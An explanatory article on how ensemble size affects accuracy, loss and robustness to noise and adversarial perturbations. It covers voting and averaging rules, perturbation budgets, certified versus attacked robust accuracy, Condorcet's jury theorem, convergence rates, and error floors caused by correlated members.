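# Ensemble size and robustness: what more models can and cannot do against noise and adversarial inputs

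## Ensembles, input perturbations and robustness guarantees

An ensemble is a group of predictive models whose outputs are combined into one prediction by a fixed rule. Each model is a member, and the number of members, K, is the ensemble size. Forecasters and machine-learning engineers build ensembles mainly because a combined prediction tends to vary less than a single member's. A second reason comes from work on neural networks, where a small, deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a network misclassify it. A group of networks seems harder to mislead than one, but how far this is true, and whether each additional member adds protection, depends on how the input is disturbed and what is required of the prediction.

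### Building and combining the members

K copies of one model would predict the same thing as a single copy, so the members have to differ. Mattei and Garreau (2023) review the usual ways of making them differ in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* In bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, each member trains on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn from the original data with replacement, so some examples occur more than once and others not at all. Random forests apply bagging to decision trees and add further randomness to how each tree grows.

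A new random seed is often enough to make neural networks differ. The seed sets the starting weights, and training can reach many different solutions, so networks with different starting weights will probably learn different final weights. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) relies only on this to keep its ensemble members diverse. Dropout takes less computation. A random mask switches off some of a network's units, and each new mask turns the same trained network into a slightly different member. A designer can also mix model families. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes detectors of spam and fake reviews that combine a convolutional network with two kinds of recurrent network.

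Ensemble members produced by varying seeds, bootstrap samples or dropout masks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Boosting does not produce exchangeable members, because it trains each new model based on the models before it. Exchangeability matters here because the effect of adding one more member is clear only when that member is of the same kind as the last.

The simplest way to combine members is to average their scores. If member k outputs the score ŷₖ for a class, the ensemble outputs (ŷ₁ + … + ŷ_K)/K and predicts the class with the highest average. Some ensembles give their members unequal weights. Under majority voting, each member votes for its highest-scoring class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes.

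Suppose three networks decide whether a photograph shows a cat (1) or a dog (0), and they give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Rounded to votes, these become 1, 1 and 0. The average vote is 2/3, which is above 0.5, so the majority says cat. A majority vote between two classes is therefore an average with a threshold at 0.5, and Mattei and Garreau use this fact to treat voting and probability averaging with one theory. The two rules can still disagree, because rounding discards each network's confidence. Here the third network's low probability pulls the average of the raw probabilities down to 0.43, so the averaging ensemble answers dog.

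The difference between voting and averaging matters when someone tampers with the photograph. Suppose all three networks gave 0.6 for the clean image, and a small change to it moved only the third, from 0.6 to 0.1. The vote would still be two to one for the original answer, but averaging would now give the other answer. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) notes that an attack on an averaging ensemble may succeed by fooling only one network, if it fools that network by a large amount. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) also considers a stricter rule, unanimity, under which the ensemble answers only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the input. An attacker must then push every member to the same wrong class to get a wrong answer, although a single dissenting member is enough to make the ensemble reject the input.

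These cases depend on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and the larger it is, the more the scores can change before the answer becomes wrong. If the photograph does show a cat, the three margins after tampering are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, and their mean, −0.13, is the margin of the averaged prediction. With only two classes, the mean of the members' margins always equals the margin of the averaged prediction. With more classes, the highest-scoring wrong class may differ between members, so the averaged prediction's margin can be larger than the mean but never smaller.

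### How much may the input change?

A perturbation is anything added to the input, deliberately or not. Any statement about robustness needs a limit on the perturbation's size, called the perturbation budget, and a norm, the rule for measuring that size. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a convenient example. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1.

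The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each of the 3,072 values to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 brightness steps in every value, or of half the full range in one value if the others stay the same. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change, regardless of how much. An ℓ0 budget of 10 allows ten values to go from black to full brightness.

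*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Changes this small should leave an image's true label the same. These budgets are conventions, and they cover a fairly narrow range of changes. A slight rotation alters nearly every pixel value and can exceed the budget, though a person sees the same object. Protection under one norm also does not carry over to another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that withstands small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against a few large ones.

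An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within the budget, so that the model errs.

### Noise, worst case and guarantee

People use "robust" for at least three different properties, and an ensemble can improve one without improving the others. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) separates three questions: how likely a random perturbation is to cause a failure, whether any perturbation within the budget causes one, and how far the nearest failure is from the input.

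No attacker chooses random noise, such as sensor grain or bits dropped in transmission, so the relevant measure is the error rate averaged over all the disturbances that might occur. Benchmarks of common image corruptions likewise average accuracy over types and severities of corruption.

In the worst case, an attacker looks at the model and picks the perturbation, so a single misclassified point within the budget counts as a failure, however rare such points are. Robust accuracy is the measure for this case, ideally defined as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs still classified correctly.

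Robustness to random noise can be far higher than robustness to adversarial inputs. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 without any defence, and it classified 94.85% of the clean test images correctly. They then sampled 100 random perturbations per image within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. For images the network had originally classified correctly, an average of 97.64% of the noisy copies were still classified correctly. Against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the same network's accuracy was 0%, so testing it with mild noise alone would have made it look close to safe. Stronger noise did more harm. At a radius of 0.12, about 31 brightness steps, the share of noisy copies classified correctly fell to 47.07%.

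An adversarial perturbation can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Consider a model whose score is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, with weights that are equal in size but some of them negative. Suppose each value moves up or down by the same small step. If the directions are random, most of the effects on the score cancel, and the net change is typically √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of a single step. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the directions so that all 3,072 effects add up, which changes the score about 55 times as much as random steps typically do. Real networks are not linear, but attackers look for perturbations whose effects add up in the same way.

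The third property is a guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) call a model r-robust at an input if every point closer than r, in ℓ2 distance, receives the same prediction as the input. A certified radius is a value of r for which this has been proved. The proof doesn't show that the prediction is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an unlimited certified radius at every image but is wrong about nine tenths of CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Some methods prove the radius outright. Others, such as randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input,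 estimate the votes by sampling, so the guarantees in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) hold with high probability.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

An attack searches for a misclassified point within the perturbation budget. It usually takes many small steps along the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Finding such a point proves that the model is not robust at that input, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed it. Scionis and colleagues observe that high robust accuracy can reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation cannot distinguish between them.

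Gradient-based attacks are known to fail on some models that still have adversarial examples. If a model first rounds its input to a few coarse levels, for instance, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and colleagues exclude such models from their ranking, along with models that randomise their predictions or run an optimisation loop to produce them, because these features tend to obstruct the standard attacks without adding much real robustness. Adaptive attacks address this problem because they are designed with full knowledge of the defence. They have broken many published defences, including several whose inventors had already tried to write adaptive attacks against them. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers turned to certified defences to end this cycle of new defences and new attacks.

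AutoAttack was an attempt to raise the standard of robustness testing. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. Its designers also call it an ensemble, but of attacks rather than models, and combining attacks helps the attacker because only one has to succeed. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. So for about 18% of the images, the attacks turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Those failures are certain, but the 75.28% is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because it counts images for which these four attacks found no adversarial example, and a better attack might find one. For ℓ2 budgets, Scionis and colleagues assembled a set of attacks that did at least as well as AutoAttack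 on 12 of 13 models they had held out for testing.

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget as much as on the attack. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, so a robust accuracy figure means very little without its norm and budget.

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper estimate of the true value, because the attacks may miss adversarial examples. Certified accuracy is a lower estimate, because an input without a proof may still be safe. If a proof covers 500 of 1,000 test images and the strongest attack fails on 700, the true robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible in practice for large models. The gap between the two estimates can be wide, and Croce and colleagues warn that certificates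 often severely understate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

### Many models, one attacker

Jonas and Evans argue for ensembles as a defence on the general principle that it should be harder to find an adversarial example that works against two or more models at the same time than one that works against a single model. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* applies this principle to voting, where the attacker has to deceive a majority of the members. *Strength in Numbers* starts from an older idea about ensembles in general, that the members' errors cancel.

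The strongest form of the argument for larger ensembles assumes that members fail independently of one another on an attacked input. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, the probability of a wrong majority falls exponentially as members are added. Suppose an attack fools each member with probability 0.3. One model fails 30% of the time, a majority of three 21.6%, a majority of eleven 7.8%, and a majority of 101 less than once in 50,000. If failures were independent, an engineer could therefore reach any level of safety by training more networks.

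The benefit of a larger ensemble depends on its members failing independently. An attacker submits the same image to all K members and, if they know the members, can search for an image on which they fail together instead of drawing one at random. An adversarial example made for one model also often fools another that learned the same task, which researchers call transfer. Jonas and Evans therefore argue that the value of an ensemble defence depends on whether the members' vulnerable regions overlap, which the number of members does not determine. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs, the attacker may not need to fool a majority of them.

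Increasing K may also stop making a difference once the ensemble is large. As an ensemble gains exchangeable members, their average approaches a fixed function, the limit predictor, so an attacker faces nearly the same target whether there are a thousand members or two thousand. Does the attacker's task keep getting harder as K grows, or does it level off, and if so, at what difficulty? The answer may differ for random noise, a chosen perturbation and a proof of robustness.

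## What a growing ensemble converges to, and how fast

The oldest theorem about ensemble size comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. In 1785 he considered an odd number of jurors who vote independently, each with the same probability p of choosing the correct verdict. If p is above one half, adding jurors makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls toward 0 instead. The theorem applies equally to K classifiers that vote between two classes. When each classifier is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time for K = 3, about 75% for K = 11 and about 98% for K = 101. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2%, about 25% and about 2% of the time for the same values of K.

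Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove this by adding two voters at a time. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing majority rests on a single vote. If the correct side leads by one, it loses when both newcomers are wrong, which has probability (1−p)². If it trails by one, it wins when both are right, which has probability p². For K = 2m+1 voters, the combined effect on the majority's accuracy is

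C(2m+1, m) × [p(1−p)]^(m+1) × (2p−1),

where C(2m+1, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of 2m+1. Only the last factor can be negative, so accuracy rises when p is above one half and falls when p is below it. With p = 0.6 and K = 1 the formula gives 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is the step from 60% to 64.8%. Later steps are smaller: 3.5 percentage points from three voters to five, and 2 points from nine to eleven.

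Even numbers of voters allow ties, and Condorcet noticed that this interrupts the rise in accuracy as voters are added. If a tie counts as an error, a majority vote of voters with 60% accuracy is right 60% of the time for K = 1, 36% for K = 2, 64.8% for K = 3 and 47.5% for K = 4. If a coin toss settles ties, adding a second voter does not change the accuracy.

### One input at a time

For any single image, the predictions of classifiers from different training runs are independent, even if the classifiers learn from the same data. Independence seems a poor assumption when we look across many images, because the classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

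For a fixed input x and training set, ensemble members differ only through random choices such as the seed, the bootstrap sample or the dropout mask. Each run of the procedure makes these choices independently, so the outputs ŷ₁(x), ŷ₂(x), … are independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, their average approaches the expected output, ȳ∞(x) = E[ŷ₁(x)]. Under voting, each class's share of the votes approaches the probability that a random member picks that class, and the ensemble's answer settles on the class with the highest probability. The limit predictor is the function that gives this limiting answer for every x. It doesn't depend on the random choices, but it still depends on the training data and procedure, and any errors they cause in the average prediction remain as an error floor.

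Members fail together because the probability p(x) that a member classifies image x correctly differs between images. With two classes, Condorcet's theorem applies to each image separately, so as the ensemble grows, its majority vote becomes reliably right where p(x) is above one half and reliably wrong where it is below. Accuracy over a test set therefore approaches the share of images with p(x) above one half, which can differ greatly from the members' average accuracy.

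Suppose the members have an average accuracy of 60%. If p(x) is 0.6 for every image, a large enough ensemble classifies nearly every image correctly. If all members classify the same 60% of images correctly and fail on the rest, adding members leaves accuracy at 60%. If p(x) is 0.8 for half of the images and 0.4 for the other half, accuracy rises from 60% with one member to 63% with five, then falls to about 62% with eleven and 51% with 101. As the ensemble keeps growing, its accuracy approaches 50%, which is worse than the average for a single member.

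*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier bounds on the error rate of a majority vote. It is never more than twice the average error rate of the members, and it is no higher than that average if the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that narrow wins for the correct answer are at least as common across the data as equally narrow defeats. The 0.8 and 0.4 example fails this condition because all its defeats are fairly narrow and all its wins are wide.

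### Why another member helps on average

Accuracy measures only whether a prediction is right. Other scores also measure how far off it is, and for many of these, adding a member to the ensemble reliably helps. Examples include squared error and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

Both are convex functions of the prediction, so the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two losses. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of predictions, so an ensemble's loss is at most the mean loss of its members. An ensemble therefore does at least as well as a randomly chosen member does on average. This does not yet show whether K members beat K−1.

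Mattei and Garreau fill the gap with an identity. Leaving out each member in turn and averaging the remaining K−1 predictions gives K smaller ensembles. The mean of their K predictions equals the full ensemble's prediction, because each member appears in K−1 of the smaller ensembles with weight 1/(K−1). In the earlier photograph example, three networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Leaving out one at a time gives averages of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.6, whose mean is 0.43, the same as the average of all three.

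By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the full ensemble is at most the mean loss of the K ensembles that lack one member. Removing a member at random therefore cannot reduce the loss on average. If the photograph shows a cat, the squared error is 0.321 for the full ensemble, and the mean squared error is 0.335 for the pairs and 0.377 for the single networks. The argument so far needs no assumption about where the members come from.

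The final step uses exchangeability. If the order of the members carries no information, every ensemble that lacks one member has the same distribution as an ensemble of K−1 members built from scratch, and therefore the same expected loss. Hence

E[L(ȳ_K)] ≤ E[L(ȳ_{K−1})],

where L is the loss, ȳ_K is the average of K predictions, and the expectation runs over the random draw of members. Albert Marshall and Frank Proschan proved a version of this inequality in 1965 in a different context. It holds for every K from 2 upwards and at every input, so it also holds for the average over a test set. It even survives an attacker who picks the worst perturbation for each ensemble, because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

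The inequality concerns expected loss, so a particular new member can still make a particular ensemble worse. Exchangeability also requires more than members of equal quality. In Mattei and Garreau's counterexample, the first two members are independent draws from the same distribution and the third is a copy of the first. All three are equally good alone, but their average is (2ŷ₁ + ŷ₂)/3, which gives the first prediction twice the weight of the second. If a single prediction has variance σ², the average of the first two has variance σ²/2, and adding the copy raises this to 5σ²/9. For any convex loss, adding the copy never lowers the expected loss and usually raises it.

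Exchangeability fails here because the first two members are always different and the copy always comes last. Shuffling the three members before use restores it. A random pair then consists of two identical members one third of the time, so its expected variance is ⅓ × σ² + ⅔ × σ²/2 = 2σ²/3, and going from two members to three again lowers the expected variance.

### How much each member adds

To find the size of the improvement, consider how far one new member moves the average. Adding ŷ_K shifts it by (ŷ_K − ȳ_{K−1})/K. For independent members with variance σ², the expected square of this shift is (σ² + σ²/(K−1))/K², which simplifies to σ²/(K(K−1)). A sharper form of Jensen's inequality turns the shift into a guaranteed gain for strongly convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Mattei and Garreau obtain

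E[L(ȳ_K)] ≤ E[L(ȳ_{K−1})] − μ(1−ρ)σ²/(K(K−1)).

Here μ measures the minimum curvature and ρ is the correlation between the outputs of two members. ρ is 1 when the members are identical, which guarantees no gain, and 0 when they are drawn independently at a fixed input. For squared error, μ is 1 and the inequality becomes an equality.

The K-th member removes 1/(K(K−1)) of the squared error that averaging can remove. That is half for the second member, a sixth for the third, and a ninetieth for the tenth. Since 1/(K(K−1)) equals 1/(K−1) − 1/K, the gains from the second member through the K-th add up to 1 − 1/K. Ten members therefore remove 90% of the removable squared error and a hundred remove 99%, so the last 90 members together remove a tenth as much as the first nine additions.

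This schedule does not depend on how accurate the members are, but it does require their predictions to have finite variance. Mattei and Garreau mention the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that the average of any number of independent draws varies exactly as much as a single draw. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is always finite and ensembles that average them don't have this problem.

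### When accuracy gets worse

Averaging can lower both expected loss and accuracy. Suppose a random member assigns the correct class of a two-class image a probability of either 0.05 or 0.55, with equal chance. A single member is right half the time, and its expected cross-entropy is 1.80. The limit predictor always assigns the correct class a probability of 0.30, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 1.20. Averaging removes the very confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalises most, but it also removes the correct predictions.

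This can happen because classification error is not convex. It is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other, so a small change in the average matters only if it crosses the threshold. Individual members scatter around the limit predictor's output, so a small ensemble's average may fall on the opposite side of the threshold from the limit by chance. A larger ensemble does so less often, which lowers the expected error where the limit is right and raises it where the limit is wrong.

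Mattei and Garreau prove this for independent members whose outputs satisfy certain regularity conditions. If the limit predictor is correct at an input, the expected error there eventually falls with each new member, but if it gives the correct class the lowest score, the expected error eventually rises. These cases cover everything except an exact tie when there are two classes. With more classes, the theorem does not cover inputs where the correct class ranks between first and last, such as second or third out of ten.

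The word "eventually" restricts the result, and it makes the proof much harder than the one for convex losses. An error that approaches its limit in proportion to 1/K can still zigzag forever, as the sequence 1/K + (−1)^K/K² does. Condorcet's even-numbered juries are a practical example. Mattei and Garreau therefore had to use precise estimates of how fast the probability of a rare deviation shrinks. They also show that the jury problem disappears for large K if members may sometimes abstain, because ties are then possible with odd numbers too.

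They illustrated the theorem on DermaMNIST, a collection of small images of skin lesions. The task was to tell melanomas from benign keratosis-like lesions, which are hard to distinguish. They trained one convolutional network with a 50% dropout rate on 1,548 images and drew a fresh dropout mask for each ensemble member. Over 500 repetitions, accuracy on the 443 test images showed no clear trend as the ensemble grew, but it rose on the images that the limit predictor classified correctly and fell on the others. A sentence in the paper's introduction swaps these two groups, but the figure captions and the theorem match the description here. Cross-entropy fell in both groups, as the theorem for convex losses requires.

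A second experiment shows the same division without any neural network. About 450 people had predicted the audience scores, out of 100, of 20 films, and Mattei and Garreau averaged random groups of up to 50 guesses. Squared error fell with group size for every film they plotted. They also tried two losses that level off for large errors, which makes them convex when the average guess is within 10 points of the truth and concave beyond that. Under these losses, larger groups did better on *Ghost in the Shell*, where the crowd's average was within 10 points, and worse on *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where it was further off. For a film about the Smurfs, where the crowd was off by 13.8 points, the losses first fell and then rose as groups grew, so a trend over small ensembles can reverse in larger ones.

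Self-consistency, a popular method for language models, samples many answers to a question from the same model and returns the most frequent one. The samples are exchangeable, so the vote converges in the same way as a vote among separately trained models. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as samples are added, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most frequent answer is correct, and that the vote has usually settled after a few dozen samples.

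Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting over 64 samples instead of using one lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

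The two findings are compatible because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. If a wrong answer is the most frequent, the right one has a share below 50%, so voting lowers accuracy on that question by less than 50 points. With four options, a right answer can lead with little more than 25% of the samples, and voting can then add nearly 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. These are hard questions for weak models, and a stronger model would have fewer questions where the most frequent answer is wrong. But a rising average is no evidence that most individual predictions are improving.

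### How fast votes settle

At a single input, a vote usually settles quickly. Let γ be the lead of the most frequent answer, meaning the probability that a random member gives it minus the probability of the runner-up. According to *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote among K independent members differs from the limit's answer with probability at most

(A − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2),

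where A is the number of possible answers. The proof bounds the chance that one particular rival catches up with the leader, then adds these chances over all rivals.

With ten classes and a lead of 0.2, about 340 members are enough to bring the bound below 1%. With a lead of 0.02, it takes about 34,000, because the required K grows with 1/γ². The bound is conservative. Condorcet's voters at 60% accuracy also have a lead of 0.2, and at K = 101 the bound on their chance of a wrong majority is 13%, while the true figure is about 2%. Still, no single ensemble size is large enough for every input, because there may always be images on which the possible members are almost evenly split.

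These near-ties determine how fast the overall error rate converges. Breiman (2001) proved in *Random Forests* that a random forest's error rate approaches a fixed limit as trees are added, for almost every sequence of random trees. Breiman concluded that adding trees does not make a random forest overfit, although the limit itself can still fit the training data too closely. Error can fall substantially as the forest grows. On a printed-letter recognition task, individual trees misclassified 19.8% of examples, while a forest of 100 trees misclassified 3.5%.

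Breiman's theorem gives no rate. An earlier analysis of a related voting method had found that the expected error approaches its limit in proportion to 1/K, and Lopes (2020), in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*, gives the constant for two classes and odd K. For each input, take the share of all possible members that would vote for the correct class, and let f be the density of these shares across the inputs. The density at one half, f(½), describes how common near-ties are. The expected error of K members is then approximately

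limit error + f′(½)/(8K),

where f′(½) is the slope of the density at one half.

The slope appears because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. Close to a tie, the vote share of K members varies around its limit with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√K). The ensemble therefore gets some inputs wrong that the limit gets narrowly right, and some right that the limit gets narrowly wrong. The error rate changes only by the difference in size between these two groups, which shrinks like 1/K. The share of inputs on which the ensemble and its limit give different answers shrinks much more slowly, like 1/√K, according to an informal derivation that Lopes cites. So an ensemble's accuracy can look settled while its answers on borderline inputs still depend on the seeds.

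Error rates also vary by chance between ensembles of the same size. Lopes shows that the standard deviation of the error rate across repeated runs is at most about f(½)/(2√K), and that some ensembles reach this bound. For a forest of 500 trees with f(½) = 0.5, the bound is 1.1 percentage points. The systematic gap to the limit is usually far smaller (0.025 points with a slope of 1), so a moderately sized ensemble's distance from the limit depends mostly on which members happen to be drawn.

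This lets a user estimate the remaining distance using a single ensemble. The calculation requires only f(½), which the user can estimate by counting how many held-out examples have vote shares close to one half. Random forests don't need held-out data, because each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training examples, and the trees not trained on an example can vote on it. Most users already compute the votes that both methods need.

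Lopes tested the estimates by training 5,000 forests of 500 trees on each of six data sets and comparing the estimates with the actual spread in the forests' error rates. The standard deviation of the error rate was below half a percentage point for every class in every data set. The bound estimated from held-out data was on average between 1.3 and 6.5 times the true value. For one class of the abalone data, the error rate was 29.0% with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, and the estimated bound was 1.94 points. A user who relies on the bound will therefore tend to train more trees than necessary, which is safer than training too few.

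### Predicting a large ensemble from three networks

Lopes's method starts from an ensemble that is already large. Neural networks take a lot of computation to train, so it would be useful to know after training two or three whether training twenty would be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues propose a way to predict this from how often the networks disagree.

Disagreement here is the probability that two members, drawn at random from the ensemble, assign different classes to a random test input. The members are drawn with replacement, so both draws pick the same member with probability 1/K, and a member never disagrees with itself. The expected disagreement of K independently trained members is therefore (1 − 1/K) × D∞, where D∞ is the average disagreement between two different networks. With three networks the expected disagreement is two thirds of D∞, and with ten it is 90%, so multiplying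 the disagreement measured with three networks by 3/2 estimates D∞. Kim and colleagues show that the random error around this curve shrinks like 1/√K.

To connect disagreement with the vote's error, let W be the share of members that misclassify a given input. Apart from ties, the majority vote can be wrong only where W is above one half. The average of W² over the data is the probability that two randomly drawn members are both wrong. With two classes, this equals L − D/2, where L is the members' average error rate and D is their disagreement, so members that disagree more often at the same error rate are less often wrong together. With more classes, two members can both be wrong and still disagree, which adds a correction of εL. Kim and colleagues estimate ε from three networks as well and scale it with K in the same way.

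What is still missing is a factor that converts "two members are both wrong" into "more than half are wrong". Kim and colleagues call this factor polarization and define it as

η = P(W > ½) / E[W²].

It lies between 0 and 4. If three quarters of the members always answer "cat" and a quarter always answer "dog", and half of the images show each animal, then W is 0.25 for the cats and 0.75 for the dogs. The average of W² is 0.3125, the majority is wrong on half of the images, and η is 1.6. The error of the vote is then at most

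η × [(1 + ε)L − D/2].

To turn this bound into a prediction, Kim and colleagues set η to 4/3 or measure it on the three networks. Suppose three two-class networks each misclassify 10% of the test inputs and any two of them disagree on 12%. Then D∞ is 12%, and D is 8% for K = 3 and 10.8% for K = 10. With η = 4/3 and ε = 0, the predicted error is 8% for three networks, 6.1% for ten and 5.3% in the limit. Going from three networks to ten would therefore reduce the predicted error by about two points, and adding any number beyond ten would reduce it by less than one more.

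The value 4/3 has weaker support than the rest of the argument. Kim and colleagues conjecture a "neural polarization law", under which η stays below 4/3 for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly. They also prove an upper bound on η, but that bound is the larger of 4/3 and an estimate from test data. With enough data the estimate approaches η itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out values above 4/3. Nor can η equal 4/3 for every ensemble size, because a single network has W equal to 0 or 1 and therefore η = 1.

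The experimental support is better. Kim and colleagues measured η for several network architectures on CIFAR-10 and other image data sets, usually with five networks per setting. Among the ensembles that fit their training data perfectly, only one had an η above 4/3. Networks that did not fit it perfectly often had higher values. On five data sets, the error predicted from three networks came very close to the measured error of larger ensembles. Earlier bounds were higher than the average error of a single member, so they were of no practical use.

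The largest of these ensembles had 20 networks, on CIFAR-10, and the others had 8 to 10. Disagreement at K = 20 has already reached 95% of its limit, so the small sizes matter less than the fact that the networks classified ordinary test images. Noise or an attack would change both how often the members err and how often they disagree, so three networks would have to be measured again under those conditions. The paper does not test whether the prediction would still hold.

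## Why shared errors set a floor

An ensemble stops improving at some point because its members tend to go wrong on the same inputs. The variance of an average gives the simplest account of this. Suppose each of K members has an output with variance σ², and any two outputs have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of K variances, each equal to σ², and K(K−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by K and its variance by K², so the variance of the average is

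σ² × (1+(K−1)ρ)/K.

The fraction is the shared-variance formula, which can also be written as ρ + (1−ρ)/K. Only the second term shrinks as members are added. The table gives the share of a single member's variance that remains.

| Correlation ρ | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33.3% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 46.7% | 28% | 20.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
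| 0.9 | 100% | 93.3% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten members remove 45% of the variance, and the next 90 remove only another 4.5%. With a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of members removes 10% of it.

The average of K members with pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of K/(1+(K−1)ρ) independent members, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. Members with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth at most five independent members, and members with a correlation of 0.5 at most two. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (Zhu, 2018) extends this count from variance to the error rate of a majority vote. Zhu calls the result speculative, and it relies on a normal approximation whose conditions fail when all pairs are equally correlated, so the count is exact for variance but only a rough guide to error rates.

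*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined stock-market calls by three language models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The correctness of their calls had a correlation of 0.96 between models, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was correct 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time.

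### Independent on one input, correlated across many

Some inputs are hard for most members of an ensemble, so the members' correctness is correlated across inputs. ρ is therefore above zero and a floor remains, even though members trained with different seeds are independent draws on any single input.

Let p(x) again be the probability that a random member classifies image x correctly, and let p be its mean over all images. Two members are both correct on image x with probability p(x)². The mean of p(x)² over the images exceeds p² by exactly the variance of p(x), so this variance is the covariance between the two members' correctness. Dividing by p(1−p), the variance of a single member's correctness, gives

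ρ = Var(p(x)) / (p(1−p)).

If all images are equally hard, ρ is 0, and if the members are either all right or all wrong on each image, ρ is 1.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the shared-variance formula to groups of language-model agents. As agents are added, the variance of the share that answer correctly approaches p(1−p)ρ, which equals Var(p(x)) by the equation above. This variance remains because adding agents averages out their individual randomness but not the differences in difficulty between inputs.

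With two classes and a majority vote, the limit predictor is wrong wherever p(x) is below one half, and the share of such inputs is the error floor. Two ensembles can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation ρ but different floors. In the earlier example with an average accuracy of 60%, where p(x) was 0.8 for half of the images and 0.4 for the rest, ρ is 1/6 and the floor is 50%. If p(x) is instead 0.7 for 80% of the images and 0.2 for the rest, the average accuracy and ρ are unchanged, but the floor is 20%. *Unanimously Bullish* explains that this happens even with three voters, because the accuracy of the majority also depends on how often all three are correct together, which the pairwise correlations do not determine.

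The hard inputs can be an entire class. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the harmful messages it sees but also 60% of the harmless ones, and half of all messages are harmful. It is right 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. But a majority vote among many such detectors, even if they are independent within each class, flags almost every message and is right only about half the time. Zhu concludes that when the classes are equally common, members should on average flag at least half of the positive cases and at most half of the negative ones.

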